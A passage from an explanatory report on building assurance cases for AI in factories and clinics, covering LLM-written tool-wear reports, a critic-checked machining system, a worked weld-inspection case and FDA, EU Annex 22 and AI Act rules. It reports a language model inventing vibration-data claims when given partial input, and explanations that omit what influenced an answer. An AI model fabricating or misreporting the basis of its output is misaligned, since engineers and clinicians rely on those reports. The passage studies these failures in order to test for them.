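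Of the 552 reports DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote, 550 matched the record completely, and the checking software could not read the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.8-Max did about as well. When DeepSeek received only the wear class and the confidence, 228 of its 349 readable reports contained invented claims about the vibration data. When it received the full record but only brief instructions, none of its 552 reports passed every check, partly because the instructions did not ask for the action code.

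As with the welding agents, a report can faithfully reflect the classifier's output and still be wrong if the classifier is wrong. This classifier had an F1 score, averaged over the three wear classes, of 98.4% on data from the three tools it was trained on, where neighbouring cuts are nearly identical. When the researchers trained it on two tools and tested it on the third, its average score fell to 55.9%.

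In 920 predictions on familiar tools, the review rule flagged nine of the classifier's ten mistakes for a person to check, along with 31 correct predictions. On a second dataset, where the classifier was weaker, it flagged 24 of 25 mistakes but sent 45 of the 146 records to a person. The system takes up more of the operator's time when the classifier is weaker.

The design also prevents the language model from suggesting a physical cause for the wear or correcting a label that looks wrong. Three experienced engineers rated reports on 100 records without knowing how each had been produced. On a five-point scale for overall quality, they gave the language model's reports 4.10, those from a basic fill-in template 3.06 and those from an improved template 3.67. Across the four qualities they rated, the improved template achieved 59% to 77% of the language model's gain over the basic one. A factory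 could therefore get most of the benefit without a language model, and with no risk of an invented number. The ratings measured engineers' opinions of the reports, and better-liked reports may not lead to better decisions about tools.

### Passing proposals through physics models

Hoang's group give language models more freedom, because their system proposes changes to the machining process. They built it for titanium rotor blades, 16 of which they machined and scanned to measure how far each departed from the design. One language model interprets the engineer's request, and others choose calculations or search a database of machining knowledge. Conventional programs must produce every important number.

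Another language model, the critic, checks that each number comes from a program's output, that each cited rule is in the database, and that the proposed correction is physically plausible and within set limits. It can send a proposal back for revision. If the proposal still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the system passes it to a person with a list of the failed checks. An engineer has to approve every recommendation before it reaches the machine.

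The researchers tested the arrangement on 75 questions with six small open models. For questions that needed at least three calculations in sequence, it raised the share with correct tool use by at least 32 percentage points over a single model with the same tools. They also tested the critic by deleting 30% of the hints about which tools a question needed. The average score for choosing the right tools was 0.67 out of 1 with the critic and 0.29 without it. The critic recovered every missing tool in 61% of these runs. The welding tests suggest that stronger models may need less of this help.

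These tests measured whether the system called the right programs, but not how often the critic would stop a dangerous correction or how often an engineer would approve one. An approval step needs its own test because people often accept wrong advice from a machine, as the trials with doctors showed.

Hoang and colleagues tested the proposed corrections only in simulation, where the error over most of the blade fell from the order of a hundredth of an inch to about a thousandth (0.025 mm). The simulations had matched the scans on where the errors were largest, but the researchers did not require them to match the size of the error at each point. If a simulation underestimates how far the thin blade bends, the system can recommend too small a correction and then wrongly confirm it in the same simulation. Machining a few blades with the corrections and scanning them would show whether the corrections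 are large enough.

The restrictions also limit the system to corrections that its programs can calculate. A factory that wanted to use it for an engine casing would have to replace the programs written for rotor blades. Checking takes little time compared with machining. The full sequence of reasoning and retrieval took 4.3 seconds, while a complex blade can take hours to machine.

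## Combining the evidence into a case for deployment

Before a factory or hospital starts using an AI system, someone has to decide whether the available proofs, test scores and trial results justify it. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can check them for mistakes.

### How an assurance case is built

An assurance case has five parts:

- The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the system detects at least 97% of cracked welds".
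- The context is the set of conditions under which the claim applies, for example one type of joint and two x-ray machines.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting it into smaller claims.
- The evidence consists of test results, proofs, trials and records.
- The doubts, which engineers call defeaters, are reasons why the claim might be false despite the evidence. For instance, the test welds may come from the same batch as the training welds.

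Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York for building such a case for a component that learns from data. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which safety requirements the component has to meet within the larger system.
2. Requirements: turn these into something measurable, such as a maximum share of missed cracks.
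3. Data: collect examples that match the intended use, and reserve some for the final test.
4. Learning: train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verification: test the finished model against the requirements.
6. Deployment: install the model and test it as part of the whole system.

Each stage supplies part of the argument, and a failed test can send the developers back to any earlier stage.

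The top claim in AMLAS is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. AMLAS assumes that these requirements are correct, which must be proven in the safety case for the whole system. A weld-inspection model could therefore have a flawless AMLAS case and still pass dangerous welds if its requirements didn't include detecting undercut.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to a car's emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. In healthcare, researchers have used explanations of a model's output as evidence in clinical safety cases, according to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026). Such evidence is weak for language models because their explanations often leave out what influenced the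 answer.

*Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for healthcare AI, distinguishes three safety claims. A developer can argue that a system cannot cause harm, that outside controls prevent it from doing so, or that people can trust it even where it could do harm. An interlock on a welding robot supports the second claim. Developers of a chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms must rely mostly on the third, which is the hardest to support because good methods for measuring trustworthiness do not yet exist. Developers therefore have a strong reason to restrict what a system can do wherever the task allows.

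### A worked case for a weld inspector

In this invented example, a factory makes 10,000 pressure-vessel welds a year, of which 100 are cracked. An inspector reads every radiograph and misses 5% of the cracks. The factory wants a concept-based system to read the radiographs first and detect cracks, lack of fusion and pores. A fixed rule would then either pass the weld or refer it to the inspector.

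The main hazard is a cracked vessel entering service. Needless repairs, which cost money and can introduce new defects, are a smaller hazard. Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for deciding how much risk is acceptable: the performance of the existing process, published standards, and the views of experts and users. The factory uses the performance of its existing process and requires the new one to miss no more than 5% of cracks.

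The proposed arrangement cannot meet this requirement unless the system is perfect. If the system misses a share m of the cracks and the inspector misses a share r of those referred, the whole process misses

m + (1 − m) × r.

With r = 5%, the total exceeds 5% if the system misses any cracks. The factory therefore has two inspectors read each referred weld. If a trial shows that together they miss 2% of the cracks, the system may miss up to 3%.

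By the rule of three, a classifier must catch all of about 100 cracked welds to support a 3% limit on its miss rate. The weld classifier that Di Francesco's group examined missed two of 64 cracks, or 3.1%, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9.5%, so it would not support that limit.

The table sets out the case, with a doubt that could defeat each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to resolve |
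|---|---|---|
| The concepts cover every forbidden defect that a radiograph can show | Engineers compare the list with the acceptance standard | Undercut is not on the list |
| The system refers at least 97% of cracked welds | It refers all of 100 cracked welds, which the factory then cuts open to confirm the cracks | The test welds may be easier than those in production |
| The crack detector responds to cracks | Its values stay the same when only the x-ray machine changes | Most of the cracked training welds may come from one machine |
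| The rule applies the standard correctly | A formal proof shows that it never passes a weld with a reported crack, and engineers check its pore limits | Someone may move the camera, which changes the size of a pore in pixels |
| Corrections do not hide defects | An audit tries every partial correction | An inspector may remove a false "lack of fusion" that was really a crack |
| Two inspectors miss at most 2% of the referred cracks | The factory plants cracked welds in a trial | The inspectors may make the same mistakes or relax after the trial |

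Some doubts lead to a change in the design. The factory can add undercut to the list or have someone look for it on the weld itself. It can also require anyone who corrects one concept on a referred weld to reread the whole radiograph before passing the weld.

The second claim depends on the quality of the test data. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting kidney failure whose reported accuracy may not hold for women, because 93.6% of its training data came from men. The factory's 100 cracked welds should likewise cover every thickness of steel and include images from both x-ray machines. The way labels are decided also affects the results. In an eye-disease study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists settled disagreements among themselves than when the researchers took a majority vote. Detectors trained on artificial defects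 did badly on real metal nuts, so artificial cracks may not be a good substitute for real ones, even though the factory normally produces only 100 cracks a year.

The case also has to state the limits of use, which here are one type of joint, a range of steel thicknesses and two x-ray machines. Software should send any other weld straight to the inspectors. The emergency brake has a similar safeguard, a monitor that checks for images unlike those in its training data.

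Once the system is in use, reinspecting a random sample of passed welds is a poor way to check the miss rate. If the system refers 5% of sound welds, it will pass about 9,400 welds a year, of which up to three are cracked. The factory would have to reinspect 63% of the passed welds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three cracked welds. Mixing welds with known cracks into the normal flow takes far fewer welds. The known cracks should come from deliberate faults or from ultrasonic testing, because cracks the system has already found would make the check too easy.

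The factory should decide in advance when it will withdraw the system:

- The system misses three or more of 60 planted cracks. A system with a true miss rate of 1% would fail this test about 2% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would fail it 95% of the time.
- A vessel fails at a weld that the system passed, and the original radiograph shows the defect.
- The system gives a reference weld different concept values when staff x-ray it again.
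- Someone changes the software, the steel or an x-ray machine without retesting.

Withdrawal is only possible if the factory still has enough trained inspectors to read every radiograph.

### Which method catches which error

Other systems need other evidence. Six methods cover most of the errors found in medical and factory AI:

- A concept audit compares each concept with expert labels and tries out corrections.
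- Altered cases have facts removed or false ones added, and experts score the answers.
- A tool-call log shows whether an agent fetched every value it needed.
- Measurement compares a part, simulation or calculation with its specification.
- An input check compares new cases with the training data and scores each subgroup separately.
- A user trial gives people a system with known errors and records what they do.

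The table shows which method would catch each error before the system is used.

| Error | Concept audit | Altered cases | Tool-call log | Measurement | Input check | User trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misnamed concept | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Harmful correction | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Omission | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| False premise accepted | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
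| Incomplete tool use | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Physically wrong output | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unfamiliar case | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Human over-reliance | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the method can find the error if the test includes enough suitable cases. Even then, the developer has to check the right quantity. The first checks on one CAD plate, for example, omitted the depth of its holes.

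Most errors are caught reliably by only one method, so a strong result from one method cannot make up for leaving out another. In the Kenyan clinics, checking GPT-4o's advice against guidelines would have missed most of the harmful advice, as well as the clinicians' tendency to follow it.

No method fully covers unfamiliar cases, because testers can include only the kinds of case they think of. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents, and its quality team approved each rating. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site but also used at a packaging site. When reports from the packaging site lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the tool rated the incidents as low or medium risk, although some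 were high.

Every rating looked reasonable to the person approving it. The company noticed the error only when it compared several months of ratings across sites. An input check at the start would have shown, with much less work, that the tool had no training data from the packaging site.

### What regulators require

Regulators increasingly ask for the parts of an assurance case, though they seldom use that term. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

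| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA credibility framework | AI evidence in decisions about drugs | Draft, January 2025 |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Software that advises clinicians | Final, January 2026 |
| EU Annex 22 | AI in drug manufacturing | Draft, July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI in listed uses and regulated products | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
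| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in industry | International standard, 2010 edition |

#### The FDA

In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration proposed seven steps for judging an AI model. A company defines the question, defines the model's role, assesses the risk, plans the tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

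In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks the fill level of every vial of a drug, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. The consequence of an error is still high, but the staff's measurements reduce the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

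That reduction is fair only for errors that the sample is likely to reveal. If a machine underfills a whole batch, measuring 20 vials will show it. If it underfills one vial in 1,000, a sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including a bad one.

The framework does not cover drug discovery, so it would not apply to an AI program's choice of TNIK as a target for rentosertib. The FDA still lists the framework as a draft, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

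FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final. It explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical references;
- it supports a health professional's decision without dictating it;
- it lets the professional understand the basis for its advice.

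A breast-ultrasound aid fails the first condition, so it counts as a device. A text-based adviser for doctors might meet all four, but the fourth is difficult for a language model because its explanation may not show the real basis for its answer. The guidance gives little direct help with this because it does not specifically mention AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They also note that the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment.

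For devices that use generative AI, the agency has so far published only a discussion paper, in August 2026. It poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The discussion paper suggests assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with bench tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, because, according to MedTech Dive, there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

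Examinations work for doctors partly because someone who answers hard questions well seldom fails badly on easy ones. This pattern is less certain for language models, which can average nearly full marks on difficult medical scenarios and still fail one completely. Much of the case for deployment would therefore have to rest on evidence from supervised clinical use.

Readers who look up these rules may find the term "super intelligence", which US agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

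#### Annex 22 and drug manufacturing

*Annex 22*, from PIC/S (an international body of medicines inspectorates), is a draft addition to the European rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines. For critical steps, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft permits only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models should not be used for these steps, but they may be used for others if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

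The draft also asks manufacturers to:

- show that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces;
- keep the test data away from the people who train the model;
- check which features of the input led to each decision;
- consider an "undecided" result when the model's confidence is very low;
- watch for changes in the input data, and assess every change to the model or process for retesting.

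A company may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process. This requirement is sensible because people often accept wrong advice from a machine. The requirement may also remove much of the saving, because under the draft someone may have to review every output.

The restriction to repeatable models makes tests easier to reproduce, but a repeatable model can make the same mistake every time. Manufacturers have asked to use language models in critical steps with suitable safeguards, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has not decided whether to allow this. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in June and July 2026 where EMA asked experts how reliably safeguards can stop invented data, and whether some decisions should stay off limits regardless of safeguards. EMA (2026)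 reported about 1,300 comments on the draft of Annex 22 and expected a final text by the end of the year. The annex was still a draft on 4 November.

#### The AI Act, machinery and functional safety

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document their data and provide for human oversight. The EU amended the act in July 2026 and postponed most of these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly to allow technical standards to be finished first. A breast-ultrasound aid would probably fall under the later date because it is a medical device. A program that only sorts finished welds may not count as high-risk, even though a missed crack could kill someone.

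The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces an older directive in January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An AI system that stops a press when it detects a hand could be one of these components, though it is debatable whether a model that no longer learns after installation has "self-evolving" behaviour. The amended AI Act also has special provisions for machinery, so a manufacturer should check which law imposes each duty.

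IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for electronic safety systems. In continuous operation, level 2 allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The standard also prescribes design and review methods, because testing alone cannot establish such low rates. Those methods assume that an engineer can trace each requirement to a piece of the program, which is impossible for a neural network made up of millions of learned numbers. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

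In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. The report contains only guidance, but a planned specification, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. For now, it is easier to leave the safety function to a conventional interlock and use AI for the rest.

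### Objections to assurance cases

One objection is that companies will produce the documents without making the system safer. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

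Software can check whether a case is complete and well organised, as *E-LENS* (2025) describes, but such a case can still rest on bad evidence. A better safeguard is to set the pass marks before testing and pay an independent reviewer to look for defeaters. There is little direct evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents, so the argument for them is mainly that they make mistakes easier to find.

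Cost is a more serious problem for small users. AMLAS alone calls for 34 pieces of evidence. The factory in the worked case could afford to produce them. It now spends £3.5 million a year on manual inspections at £350 each, and having two inspectors read about 600 referred welds would cost roughly £0.4 million. A workshop with 200 welds a year would save only about £60,000 and would need 50 years to collect 100 cracked welds.

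The usual answer, matching the effort to the risk as the FDA's framework does, helps with harmless uses, but a crack is as dangerous in a small workshop as in a large factory. Small users could pool their test welds or buy a system whose supplier has done so, and then test the system on their own equipment. Hospitals face a similar choice. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed separate rules for models that academic medical centres build for their own use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

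The hardest objection to an assurance case is that it describes one version of a system, while suppliers replace language models every few months. A hospital that keeps the old version also keeps faults that the new one may have fixed, but if it updates, some of its evidence no longer applies.

Regulators and researchers have two partial solutions for keeping the case for deployment current as a system changes. Under an FDA scheme for medical devices, a company can get approval in advance for a list of planned changes and the tests that each must pass. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes systems in which monitoring triggers new tests and updates the case automatically. Bench tests suit this approach because a computer can repeat them overnight. But if developers choose each new version by its score on the same test, the score will gradually overstate how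 good the system is, so they need new test cases.

Trials with people cannot keep up in this way. The results of the Kenyan trial appeared almost a year after it ended, and by then newer models had overtaken the one it tested. Developers can reduce the problem by relying on safeguards outside the model. In the tool-wear system, a fixed rule chooses the action and the language model only writes the report, so a new language model cannot change the action. The evidence for the rule and the classifier remains valid, and only the reports need retesting. A chatbot that gives free-form medical advice has no such separation, so developers must gather much of the evidence again for each new version.
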